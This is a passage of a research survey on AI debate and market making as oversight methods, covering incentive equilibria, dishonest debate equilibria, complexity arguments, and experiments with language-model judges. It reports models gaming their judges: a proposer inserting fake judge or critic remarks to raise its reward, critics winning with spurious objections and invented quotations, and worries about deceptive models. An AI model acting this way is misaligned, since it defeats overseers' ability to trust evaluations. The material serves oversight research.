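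Real prediction markets have this problem too. The standard design rewards each trader for improving on the previous forecast. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) explains that this makes honesty the best policy for traders who consider only their immediate reward, but that long-term strategy badly weakens the incentive to be honest.

*Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that traders always delay when their pieces of information are strong complements, which roughly means that each piece is worth more to someone who has the others. If the traders are ordered by their last turns, then in every equilibrium each trader after the first reveals nothing until the previous one has had a last chance to trade. The lamp with seven switches is an extreme case of complementary evidence. These theorems are about several competing traders, so they don't carry over directly to a single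 adversary.

Hubinger regards the need for myopia as an advantage of market making over debate. Debate needs debaters who care only about the current debate, and a developer would find it hard to tell whether a model's planning extends beyond it. In market making, any multi-step planning is unacceptable, so the developer only has to detect whether it exists. He suggests using the predictor to help check both models for such planning.

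When Shah asked how to train an adversary like this, Hubinger answered that some common training methods at least create no incentive against myopia. Guaranteeing myopia would require further constraints and tools for inspecting the model's reasoning, and he called it "pretty unknown" whether these would work. Shah thought the scheme would break here. Training rewards the adversary one step at a time, but each statement also changes the situation it faces next, so its training doesn't correspond to any standard game or planning problem. Debate, by contrast, is a zero-sum game, and there are convergence results for such games.

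Another way to discourage withholding is to make each piece of evidence matter less. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) designed a market that pays for evidence as well as forecasts. Once the market has collected a set number of pieces, it can settle a question by picking an answer at random, favouring answers with more support. If that number is 1,000, withholding one piece changes an answer's share of the support by at most 0.1 percentage points. They prove that a trader can gain little by withholding evidence or misreporting a belief. The design suits questions such as which of two AI models answers more test questions correctly, but it wouldn't suit the pump case, where one document can reverse the meaning of another.

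### Citing the predictor's own answers

Shah's other main objection was that market making can answer fewer questions than debate. A debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, while a market-making judge has to work out the answer from the statements shown. He therefore compared debate to PSPACE and market making to NP, the class of problems where a yes answer has a single proof that can be checked efficiently. For example, to establish the sum of a long list in market making, the adversary would have to show nearly every addition, because the judge has no reason to trust a claim about the sum of half the list.

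Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor. For the list of eight numbers used earlier, it would argue that the total is 118 because the predictor gives 50 for the first half and 68 for the second. The judge checks that 50 and 68 make 118. It accepts only arguments of this kind, unless the list has just one number and the total is obvious. If the predictor is right about all shorter lists, the adversary can correct any wrong total for this one. So the adversary can exploit any predictor except one that is right about lists of every length, and the judge needs to read only one statement.

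Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, extends this idea to EXP, the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in exponential time. Suppose a program runs for 2^100 steps. Nobody could write out the whole run, but any step's number has at most 31 digits, so the adversary can make claims about single steps. The judge accepts a claim about step 1,000 only if it follows from the predictor's answers about earlier steps under the program's rules. Correct answers can then build up from the program's starting state to its last step.

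When statements can also contain pointers, which stand for texts too long for the judge to read, market making reaches R, the class of all yes-or-no questions that some program is certain to answer eventually. Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, proves that amplification, like market making, reaches EXP without pointers. In amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who can consult that model.

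This procedure requires the judge to trust the predictor's answers to questions the judge can't check. Early in training, many of those answers will be wrong, and the adversary can cite them. The judge's feedback then trains the predictor to make more mistakes.

Some mistakes can also support each other. Suppose the predictor says that 2 + 5 = 8 and that 8 − 5 = 2. The adversary can defend each answer by citing the other, and a judge who checks only the rearrangement will find nothing wrong. Shah meant these sums to stand for much longer equations, where the judge can follow the algebra but can't verify the result.

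Lists avoid such circles because each half is shorter than the whole. Another commenter thought that judges would naturally prefer arguments from simpler cases, since a half-trained predictor is more likely to be right about them. The commenter expected correct answers to spread gradually from there to harder cases. Shah replied that outside arithmetic it's often unclear which case is simpler. Hubinger believed that a judge could, in theory, insist on simpler cases for any question a computer can answer. Shah agreed that this was possible in theory but didn't expect a person to manage it.

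Debate offers some protection against circular arguments. A debate follows a path from one claim to the claims that support it, so the opponent can point out when the path returns to its starting point. This works only if the circle is short enough to fit into the debate.

Another commenter pointed out that errors can also accumulate without any circles. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of pairs of numbers, makes its errors independently, and learns everything about longer lists from the judge's additions. It will be right about a list of 128 numbers only if it was right about all 64 pairs, and the chance of that is about 53%. If it got a pair wrong, a correct answer about the whole list may increase its loss, because the judge is working from a wrong answer about one of the halves.

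In a discussion of the complexity proofs, one reader objected that no physical machine could play these equilibria, so the proofs can't establish that a real trained system is safe. The reply was that it's still useful to know what a method would do if training worked perfectly. That seems right, but it isn't enough for the citing argument, because a predictor's small errors carry over to every question that depends on it, while a slightly imperfect debater may lose only a few debates.

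### Questions that take very long to settle

Wei Dai, another commenter, asked what the predictor would do with a question that takes people far longer to settle than any in its training. He imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about this for centuries and still haven't settled it.

The answer depends partly on the stopping rule. If training always ends after a fixed number of statements, the predictor learns to forecast the judge's view at that point. On a hard question, that view could be almost random, since it depends on the judge's background and on which arguments came up first. If training instead continues until the forecast settles and discards questions that take too long, the predictor never trains on the kind of question Dai had in mind.

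Hubinger preferred the second rule, but said that nobody could yet predict how the model would extend what it had learned. He guessed that current methods, scaled up, would produce a deceptive model. He presented market making as a good target for training, but didn't claim to know how to make a model pursue it on unfamiliar questions.

Dai was particularly worried about urgent, very high-stakes decisions, such as whether to join an AI-run system of government or how to respond to extortion by a hostile superintelligence. People would want an answer long before their views could settle. Even a perfect forecast of their eventual view would be hard to verify, because nobody could run the exchange to its end.

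### Market making with language models

In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes (2024) built a small version of the method, showing that openly available language models can play both roles. He hadn't yet implemented the training steps and didn't evaluate how well the method works.

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy using 16 models from three families. In each run, the same model played both the judge and the adversary. As the judge, it answered a question with a claim, its reasoning and a number from 0 to 1. As the adversary, it then wrote one sentence intended to move that number as far as possible, without making up information. The judge gave a new number after reading the adversary's arguments so far, and the exchange repeated until the last three numbers were within 0.2 of each other or the judge had made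 ten judgments.

The table shows the average change in accuracy between the first judgment and the last, in percentage points:

| Test | GPT models | Qwen3 models | Llama 3 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 (general knowledge) | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS (commonsense morality) | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
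| ETHICS (justice) | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. The Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters gained 20 points on the justice test, but accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test. Gho and colleagues conclude that medium-sized models benefit most, because small ones reason poorly and large ones have less room to improve. The results only partly support this, since the largest Llama model gained 17 points on TruthfulQA, more than any smaller one.

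They also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but this comparison is hard to judge because they don't give the debate results or the number of questions. They didn't ask the models to reconsider their first answers without an adversary, so some of the gains may come from a second attempt.

The experiment differs from Hubinger's proposal in more important ways. It had no human judge and no training, so the model acting as predictor gave its own opinion and never learned to forecast anyone else's. The adversary was told to move the number but got no reward for doing so, which meant it could not learn to withhold evidence. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith and did not test deceptive behaviour.

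Their stopping rule is also much weaker than Hubinger's idea of a settled forecast. A run can end after the third judgment, when the model has been given only two one-sentence arguments. If the three judgments were 0.45, 0.55 and 0.62, the rule would count the model's view as settled, even though its answer had changed from no to yes.

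## Equilibria in which the judge is misled

Debate and market making both settle on whatever the judge finds convincing in the end, so both depend on how well the judge weighs arguments. Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020) starts from a judge who weighs them badly. In his example, someone asks an AI adviser for a short delivery route but approves any route the adviser calls "peaceful" or "democratic" without checking the distances. Demski calls the example a little absurd, but Liu and colleagues found that real people are susceptible to similar tricks.

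Demski also assumes that this judge will correct a mistake once somebody explains it well enough. Debaters can then use replies to point out the judge's mistakes. Irving and colleagues instead use replies to let a reliable judge settle questions too large to check. That use is related to factored cognition, the idea that people can answer a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. Demski wanted a case for debate that doesn't depend on that idea.

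### Bad arguments and their rebuttals

The first of the two premises in Demski's argument is that whenever a proposal is bad, somebody could explain to the judge why. It comes from Armstrong (2019), who asked in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* whether a world could be terrible by people's own values without anybody being able to tell them how. Armstrong found this hard to imagine, because people's values come from people, and a violation that nobody could even summarise hardly seems to be a violation. But he also thought a powerful AI might build a world whose faults are too complex to describe, because there is a limit to what anyone can describe to a person, especially without changing that person's values in the process.

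Armstrong imagined a trustworthy AI giving the explanation, but was very sceptical that anybody could build one. In a debate, the explanation comes from a system rewarded for objecting, which will also find clever objections to good proposals. Demski therefore adds a second premise, that whenever an objection is bad, somebody could explain why. The premise also covers bad replies to the objection, bad replies to those replies, and so on.

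Both premises require only that a sound explanation exists. One commenter pointed out that the judge must also recognise that the explanation applies to the argument in question. The opponent must also find the explanation, which may be impossible if the argument is obfuscated.

### Scoring each statement

The next step is to design rules under which bad objections lose. In Demski's version, Alice makes a proposal, and she and Bob then take turns until one of them concedes or the debate ends at random. The judge assesses each statement as if nobody will answer it. A debater whose statement seems to decisively refute the previous one gains 1 point, and the opponent loses 2. Conceding or making an unconvincing statement earns no points.

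Demski's example is about how to spend a $100 bill that somebody has found:

| Statement | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: buy a kitten | 0 | 0 |
| Bob: your next flat may not allow pets, so buy doughnuts for your colleagues | −2 | +1 |
| Alice: your friend Sally would take the kitten, and your colleagues avoid doughnuts | +1 | −2 |
| Bob concedes | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −1 | −1 |

Bob would have done better to concede at once. In general, whether conceding is better depends on how likely Alice is to refute him. Suppose her proposal is sound and Bob has a false rebuttal that will convince the judge. Let p be the chance that the debate ends straight after his turn, and q the chance that Alice refutes him if it doesn't. His expected score is 1 − 2(1 − p)q, so conceding is better when (1 − p)q is more than 1/2. If Alice always refutes lies, conceding is better whenever p is below 1/2.

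With a penalty of 1 point, Bob's expected score would be 1 − (1 − p)q. This can't be negative, so he would never have a reason to concede. Even if Alice is certain to refute him when she gets a turn, he gains p on average from the chance that she doesn't get one. These are his expected scores when p is 10%:

| Chance that Alice refutes the lie | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.80 | +0.10 |
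| 80% | −0.44 | +0.28 |
| 50% | +0.10 | +0.55 |

The points accumulate, so a debater who has lied once faces the same choice as before and has no special reason to keep lying. In a debate with a single verdict at the end, by contrast, a debater caught in a lie can win only by persuading the judge again.

Honest play is an equilibrium under these rules if the debate is likely enough to continue. Both debaters tell the truth and concede when they have nothing true to add, and a debater who lied would lose more than they gained. The whole debate then consists of a good proposal and a concession. Demski saw a practical drawback, because the debaters would get little practice at refuting lies.

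### Equilibria that protect a lie

The same penalty can also keep an honest debater quiet. Suppose Alice's proposal is false and Bob can refute it truthfully. Refuting it earns him 1 point, but he loses 2 if she then wins the judge back with another lie. With p at 10%, he does better to say nothing if the chance of her winning the judge back is above 56%.

If every argument has a convincing false rebuttal, honest play is therefore only one of several equilibria. The simplest case is one in which only a lie can rebut a true statement and only the truth can rebut a lie. Two opposite patterns of play are then both equilibria:

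| Pattern | Reply to a true statement | Reply to a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Concede | Rebut it with the truth |
| Dishonest | Rebut it with a lie | Concede |

In either pattern, a debater who attacks when it should concede earns 1 point and then probably loses 2, for an average of −0.8 points when p is 10%. A debater who concedes when it should attack gives up a point. Alice opens with the truth in the honest pattern and with a lie in the dishonest one, because she would lose 2 points by doing the opposite.

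Real lies can contradict each other, so Bob could answer one lie with another and expect Alice to concede, which would break the dishonest pattern. But another bad equilibrium survives, in which Bob concedes whatever Alice proposes because she would rebut any objection, and she would rebut it because he would then concede. Alice has no reason to prefer a true proposal to a false one, and the transcript consists of a proposal and a concession, as in the honest equilibrium.

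Demski pointed out that there may be many equilibria, and compared the situation to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can gain a little by hurting the other a lot. Other models of debate have the same problem. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) often finds many equilibria for the same settings, and narrows them down by assuming a planner steers the debaters to the most truthful one. A developer has only the training process to steer them. A dishonest equilibrium would also defeat the safety case by Buhl and colleagues.

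### A side that can argue for ever

Demski chose a penalty of 2 because he thought a zero-sum debate would encourage the losing side to keep arguing. If a liar always has another convincing reply, the verdict depends on who speaks last, so the liar has about an even chance of winning by continuing and is certain to lose by conceding. A zero-sum version of his scoring, where a rebuttal takes 1 point from the opponent, doesn't solve this. A lie earns 1 point and loses it if the opponent answers, so lying raises the liar's expected score whenever there is any chance that the opponent won't answer.

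Rohin Shah replied in the comments on Demski's post that the outcome depends on whether false rebuttals eventually run out, not on the scoring rule. If they do run out and the debate is long enough, the honest side has the last word, so it wins even under ordinary zero-sum rules, and honesty is the only equilibrium. If they never run out, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. The players can see only that every statement has a rebuttal, so nothing in the game distinguishes honest play from dishonest play.

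Demski accepted this and added a note to his post that a human judge cannot tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one if a dishonest player can argue forever. He also conceded that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring to a zero-sum one.

Demski prefers to assume that false rebuttals always exist but are harder to find during training than true ones. A debater that has learned to be honest might then stay honest, because lying would bring no benefit unless it learned to lie well in a single training step. This argument is about training, and it would hold only as long as the debaters weren't good enough to find the false rebuttals. Demski said that spelling this out had made him somewhat less confident in debate.

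Shah's argument is strongest for claims that a debater can make whether or not they are true. It is weaker for checkable evidence, because Alice can disclose an amendment to the contract only if there is one. When a debate rests on such documents, the honest debater can present evidence that a liar can't, although this helps less the more the debate depends on interpretation.

Even if false rebuttals do run out, the judge may run out of time first. One commenter imagined a debate in which the first statement takes 10 minutes to explain and each reply takes twice as long as the one before, so the tenth statement would take about 85 hours.

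A liar may also ignore the honest side's argument. In Demski's example, one player shows that 2 + 2 is 4 using smaller sums. The other argues that 2 + 2 is 5 because 2 + 3 is 6, without looking for a mistake in the first argument. If the debate follows the second argument, it can move from one false sum to another without ever reaching a contradiction. Shah preferred rules that make each side dispute a specific claim by the other. If debates still tended to follow the endless argument, he suggested exploring both sides' arguments in parallel, which would take twice the work.

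### When everyone gives the false answer

Honest play is an equilibrium in Demski's game, but *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) describes debates in which the only equilibrium is for every debater to give the false answer. The judge in this model, like the one in feature debate, ignores that an interested party picked the evidence.

The debaters know which of two possible answers is true. They announce their answers one at a time, each hearing the earlier ones. If they all agree, the judge has to accept their answer. If not, every debater presents evidence for its own answer over many rounds, and the judge picks the answer with more support. The reward then goes to a randomly chosen debater who gave the winning answer. Suppose evidence for the truth is slightly stronger, but the debaters very slightly prefer the judge to be wrong.

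With three debaters, any answer that two of them support wins, because they present about twice as much evidence as the third. If the first two disagree, the third decides the result and has a 50% chance of the reward either way, so its slight preference for lying decides its answer. The second debater can foresee this, so if the first has told the truth, the second does better to lie and split the reward with the third than to tell the truth and split it three ways. The first debater therefore expects to lose by telling the truth. It lies, and the others lie too.

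With two debaters, the result is the opposite. If they disagree, they present equal amounts of evidence, and the truth wins because the evidence for it is slightly stronger. So both tell the truth. But if the false answer is slightly easier to support, both lie, even if they would slightly prefer the judge to be right.

Sornwanee proves that the same pattern holds for any even or odd number of debaters, provided that these differences are small and the debate is long enough. A judge who could check what the evidence implied wouldn't be misled this way, because the majority's advantage comes from the judge counting evidence. When the judge does count evidence, adding a third debater can replace a true answer with a false one. With either two or three debaters, nobody presents any evidence because the debaters all agree.

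### Should debaters be strict opponents?

Before Demski's post, Kovařík (2020) argued in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* that debate needs fully opposed rewards. He was worried about well-meant changes to the rules, such as penalising both debaters if the judge ends up confused. That penalty would probably improve discussions between people, but in AI debate it could stop a debater from pointing out a real flaw.

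In his example, Bob notices a fatal flaw in Alice's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise his chance of winning by 5 percentage points, but there is also a 10% chance that it would confuse the judge. Suppose that the debate is otherwise even, that the 5 points apply only if the judge isn't confused, and that a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0:

| | Bob stays silent | Bob points out the flaw |
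|---|---|---|
| Bob wins | 50% | 49.5% |
| Alice wins | 50% | 40.5% |
| The judge is confused | 0% | 10% |
| Bob's reward if confusion is a draw | 0.5 | 0.545 |
| Bob's reward if both then lose | 0.5 | 0.495 |

Bob points out the flaw if confusion counts as a draw, and hides it if confusion counts as a loss for both. Kovařík expects the same conflict whenever the debaters' rewards aren't fully opposed, because they can then gain by misleading the judge to protect their combined reward.

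Demski's scoring has no penalty for confusion, and he agreed that such a penalty could discourage honest objections. But his scoring can still fail on a flaw like this one. Suppose Bob has a 30% chance of convincing the judge of the flaw, and Alice, if she gets a turn, has a 20% chance of refuting him with a lie. If p is 10%, Bob's expected score for speaking is 0.3 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.06, so he stays silent even though the flaw is fatal. In a zero-sum debate that he would otherwise lose, mentioning the flaw could not make his result worse.

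The zero-sum rule also has a drawback. Suppose Alice's proposal is sound, so Bob will lose unless he confuses the judge, and a false objection has a 10% chance of doing that. If confusion counts as a draw, raising the objection increases his expected reward from 0 to 0.05. Counting confusion as a loss for both would remove this incentive, but it would also discourage debaters from raising a real objection that the judge can't tell from a false one. For oversight, missing a fatal flaw is probably worse than hearing a false alarm that Alice can answer. For that reason, and because Demski has withdrawn most of his argument for the other side, Kovařík has the better case.

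Demski argues that if developers had a tool to detect when a model was planning to deceive them, they could penalise lying in a game where both debaters can be honest, but the same penalty might stop training from working in a debate that requires one side to defend a false answer. This problem matters less under the 2018 rules, which let both debaters give the same answer.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) also argues against zero-sum rewards. It treats debate as cheap talk, meaning that a debater can make any statement, true or false, without a direct penalty. Such a game always has a babbling equilibrium, in which statements carry no information and the judge does no better than without a debate. The paper proposes rewarding both debaters for how much the judge learns about the true answer from their statements.

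Their theory supports this less than it seems to, because it compares the worst equilibrium of competitive debate with the best equilibrium of collaborative debate. A developer also couldn't calculate the proposed reward exactly without knowing the true answer. Babbling is a risk when debaters can only make claims without evidence, but it is no longer an equilibrium if one side can gain by showing the judge a document that proves its case.

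Even fully opposed rewards don't guarantee that debaters will oppose each other. A commenter on Kovařík's post pointed out that two AI systems with opposite goals may cooperate if they hold different beliefs. Kovařík gave the example of two enemies who agree that one of them should eat a piece of food, because the eater thinks it is chocolate and the other thinks it is poison. He expected such cases to be rare between copies of the same model.

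### A judge who stops answering the question

Collman (2021), in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, argues that very capable debaters could persuade a judge to stop trying to answer the question, even if everything they say is true. Suppose the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers 4. Bob instead describes a practical way to reduce the risk of human extinction, and argues that choosing his answer would do more good.

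Collman reasons that a judge who cares about consequences is really deciding which verdict would be best for the world. The judge can use Bob's advice whoever wins, so its usefulness alone is no reason to choose him. But verdicts also train the debaters, and choosing Bob encourages them to offer such advice in future. Debaters who know enough will nearly always have something more valuable to say than the answer to the question. Bob could include the answer, 4, with his advice, but if answers have a maximum length, even that takes up space he could use for more advice.

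Collman was more than 99% confident that this is a problem for optimal play with human judges of this kind. He was less sure about its practical importance, estimating a 70% chance that the problem was too serious to ignore and that he had not overlooked a trivial fix.

He didn't think a steady supply of valuable advice would be bad in itself. But a developer could no longer direct training by choosing the questions, or keep debate safe by asking only questions on which honest answers reliably win. Debaters would also have more ways to exploit a judge's biases, such as a weakness for bold plans to save the world.

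One commenter objected that a rational judge would choose 4 if choosing Bob's answer were a mistake, and that there would be no problem if it weren't. On this view, only an irrational or manipulated judge would go wrong. Collman replied that it may sometimes be right to choose an answer that ignores the question, and that this makes manipulation harder to detect. When a judge passes over the correct answer, the developer can't easily tell whether the judge had a good reason or was tricked.

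Another commenter asked what would happen after training, when the verdict was no longer used to train the debaters. Collman thought the debaters would probably go back to answering the question if training signals had been their only persuasive reason for ignoring it. He was mainly concerned about the training period.

Someone else expected debaters this powerful to damage the judge's mind rather than offer useful plans. Collman agreed that debate could fail in many ways, but said his problem would arise even if debate worked. He compared it to asking when to have lunch in a burning building, where few judges would reward the debater who suggests one o'clock over the one who mentions the fire.

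This comparison makes the judge's choice look sensible and shows how much the argument depends on the stakes. Current debaters seldom know anything so urgent that a judge would drop the question for it. Collman expects debaters to change gradually, first adding to their answers and only later ignoring the question.

He considered several remedies. Hiding the debaters' answers from everyone except the judge doesn't help, because the judge's verdict still trains the debaters. A judge who always follows rules might be persuaded to stop, and may not have the values a developer wants to rely on. An extra AI system could argue for following the rules, but if it had a persuasive argument, the best debaters would already have anticipated it and answered the question.

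Restricting the verdict to yes or no, or to a short list of answers, works better in practice, although it makes debate less useful for open questions. In the pump case, the judge can find only that the pumps were on time or late, so Bob can't win with advice about something else. But this restricts only the verdict, and Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) find in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict doesn't determine what else the transcript conveys to the judge.

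## What experiments with language models show

Experimenters can bring language models closer to the strong play that the theory assumes by picking the best of many attempts or by training them.

In the main recent experiments, the two debaters have different roles. The proposer writes a solution to a problem, and the critic comments on it, usually attacking it. In some versions the proposer then writes a rebuttal. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct, and the proposer wins if the judge accepts it.

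### Picking the best of many attempts

The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this kind of debate in 2026 without training any models. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each exchange with a single "yes" or "no". The researchers used the judge's probability of "yes" as the proposer's chance of winning.

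Best-of-n selection draws n solutions at random, with replacement, and keeps the one with the highest score. A solution ranked r-th from the bottom among N has a (r/N)^n − ((r−1)/N)^n chance of being selected. With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance, compared with 2% for a random pick. Raising n therefore selects a debater's solutions more strongly for winning.

The critic's selection works the same way, except that it favours critiques that lower the proposer's chance. In a rough version of backward induction, the researchers first work out how well each solution does against the critic's selection, and then use those results to select among the solutions.

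The experiments used 28 problems that Sonnet solved between 5% and 60% of the time. LiveCodeBench contains programming contest problems, ARC-AGI-1 contains puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, and miniF2F contains theorems to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The main measure was how often the selected solution was correct. The second column of the table gives the effect of stronger selection, and the last two columns give the effect of adding each round.

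| Problems | Selecting by the judge's score alone | Adding a critic | Adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises further |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Accuracy rises by about 20 points | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises further |
| miniF2F | Some over-fitting to the judge | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls |

On LiveCodeBench, selecting solutions more strongly by the judge's score raised the proposer's win rate but made its solutions worse, so the proposer was finding solutions that fooled the judge. Adding a critic removed this effect. On miniF2F, the rebuttal raised the win rate and lowered accuracy, which suggests that proposers were persuading the judge to accept faulty proofs.

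A debate also produces more text than a single solution, so the researchers let some proposers use as much text for thinking as the longest debate had used. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but the extra thinking helped more on miniF2F.

The trends were similar on 30 randomly chosen problems and across several debaters and judges. But the samples were small, and the critics had to write without thinking first. They often claimed several flaws and withdrew those claims before finding a real flaw, which gave the judge reason to distrust them.

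### Does the critic have to improve too?

When Arcadia Alignment used best-of-10 selection for the critic as well as the proposer, the solutions were only about as accurate as they were with an ordinary critic.

A critic affects which solution comes out on top only if it changes their ranking. These invented scores show how an ordinary critic might already have done all that is needed:

| | Judge alone | Ordinary critic | Best critic |
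|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Correct solution | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The ordinary critic puts the correct solution ahead. The best critic lowers both scores and leaves the order alone.

The researchers call their result inconclusive because stronger selection relies on fewer texts, which makes the estimates noisier. They could have missed a small benefit. The effect also varied between problems, which the average does not show. Stronger critics helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench problems, mainly because they were better at working out numerical counterexamples.

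One of those problems is to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer's formula was wrong. A weak critique tested it on several small networks and concluded that it was right for all of them, leaving the proposer with a 59% chance of winning. A strong critique claimed that the correct answer for one of the same networks, with two points joined to a centre, was 4. It pointed out that the formula gives 6, and the proposer's chance of winning fell to zero.

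The formula does fail on this network, but the correct answer is 5. The first step reaches one of the points, and reaching the other from there takes four more steps on average. So the judge reached the right verdict because of a false claim. A rebuttal could have exposed that claim, but the formula would still have failed.

A follow-up analysis in the comments found that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot. Looking for the most damaging critique made little difference, except on LiveCodeBench when there was also a rebuttal. An equilibrium guarantee depends on the strongest reply, but much of the gain here may come from making a noisy judge more consistent.

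### Training the proposer and the critic

Selection can only find arguments that a model already produces occasionally, but training can make rare arguments common. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both the proposer and the critic. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not trained and voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

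The problems resembled those in a US school mathematics competition. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by only two points, but its effect later in training was more important. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert remarks that seemed to come from the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the proposer didn't learn this trick, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This is an advantage because a developer who doesn't have the correct answers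 can't tell when to stop training.

In two other tests without a critic, the researchers showed the judge two solutions to compare or made the proposer number its steps. Both did worse than the plain version, so the benefit doesn't come from just any change of format. Slower learning is harder to rule out as part of the explanation, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the proposer, which could have delayed the tricks.

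The critics' instructions made little difference by the end of training. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and others to find fault, but both groups learned to attack and nitpick because that earned the reward. This supports studying debate through the players' payoffs.

In Google DeepMind's preliminary tests, debates against a fixed critic did no better than having no critic, and the researchers concluded that the critic must train alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment's results suggest instead that a fixed critic can help. One possible reason for the difference is that selection handles each problem separately, while a model in training can learn a trick on one problem and use it on thousands of others, and a fixed critic never learns to expose it. The Google DeepMind result is more relevant to deciding how to train debaters, but it comes from early runs for which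 the paper gives few details.

The critic can also learn to fool the judge. Before the researchers limited critiques to 150 words, critics won almost every debate by writing at length. The same paper describes another group's training runs, which used the smaller model Qwen3-30B on easier mathematics problems. In those runs, too, the proposer became more accurate even as the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

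These results are compatible because a poor judge can still accept correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The proposer gains by being correct, so its accuracy can improve even though the judge rejects most correct solutions. More accurate proposals therefore don't show that the judge's verdicts are sound.

To test whether training had settled, the Google DeepMind researchers paired each debater with opponents from 5% of training earlier and later in the same run. The critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer for roughly the first 40%. After those points, neither improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycling. These results are encouraging, but the test could miss a slow cycle or a winning reply that no version had learned.

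### When a rebuttal is worth having

The Google DeepMind researchers also tested adding a rebuttal. It gave no benefit in early runs with the normal judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. With the weakened judge, adding a critic improved results, and adding a rebuttal after the critic improved them further. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal led to nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

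Critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations from the solution, and proposers replied with accusations and capital letters. Even so, the rebuttal seemed to draw the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested rebuttals without training. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, and the critic could agree or disagree with the solution. The paper compared this setup with a single adviser, a proposer who defends its solution unopposed. The test set had 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid puzzles. Gains are measured in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions equally.

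| Debater | Judge | Problems | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. In the three pairings where debate helped, removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Those judges usually checked the critic's objection themselves, so they needed little from the proposer's reply.

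In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and adding it made the judge check less. When gpt-oss-20B judged correctly after hearing only the proposer, it had done some checking of its own in 67% to 82% of cases. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%.

An extra turn seems most useful when the judge can't test an objection alone and the proposer can help test it. This fits the complexity theory, in which replies lead the judge to something small enough to check. The miniF2F results suggest that a reply can also keep the judge from rejecting a wrong solution.

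*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recounts that Khan and colleagues (2024) found gains from debate when only the debaters could read the relevant text, while Kenton and colleagues (2024) found weak or no gains when the judge could see everything. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained debaters against copies of themselves and found that judges became more accurate. Before these studies, people had judged one-turn and two-turn debates about long texts, and neither kind of debate significantly improved their accuracy.

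People seem to benefit from debates between current models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with a single adviser. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Among AI judges in one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

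### Speaking first or last

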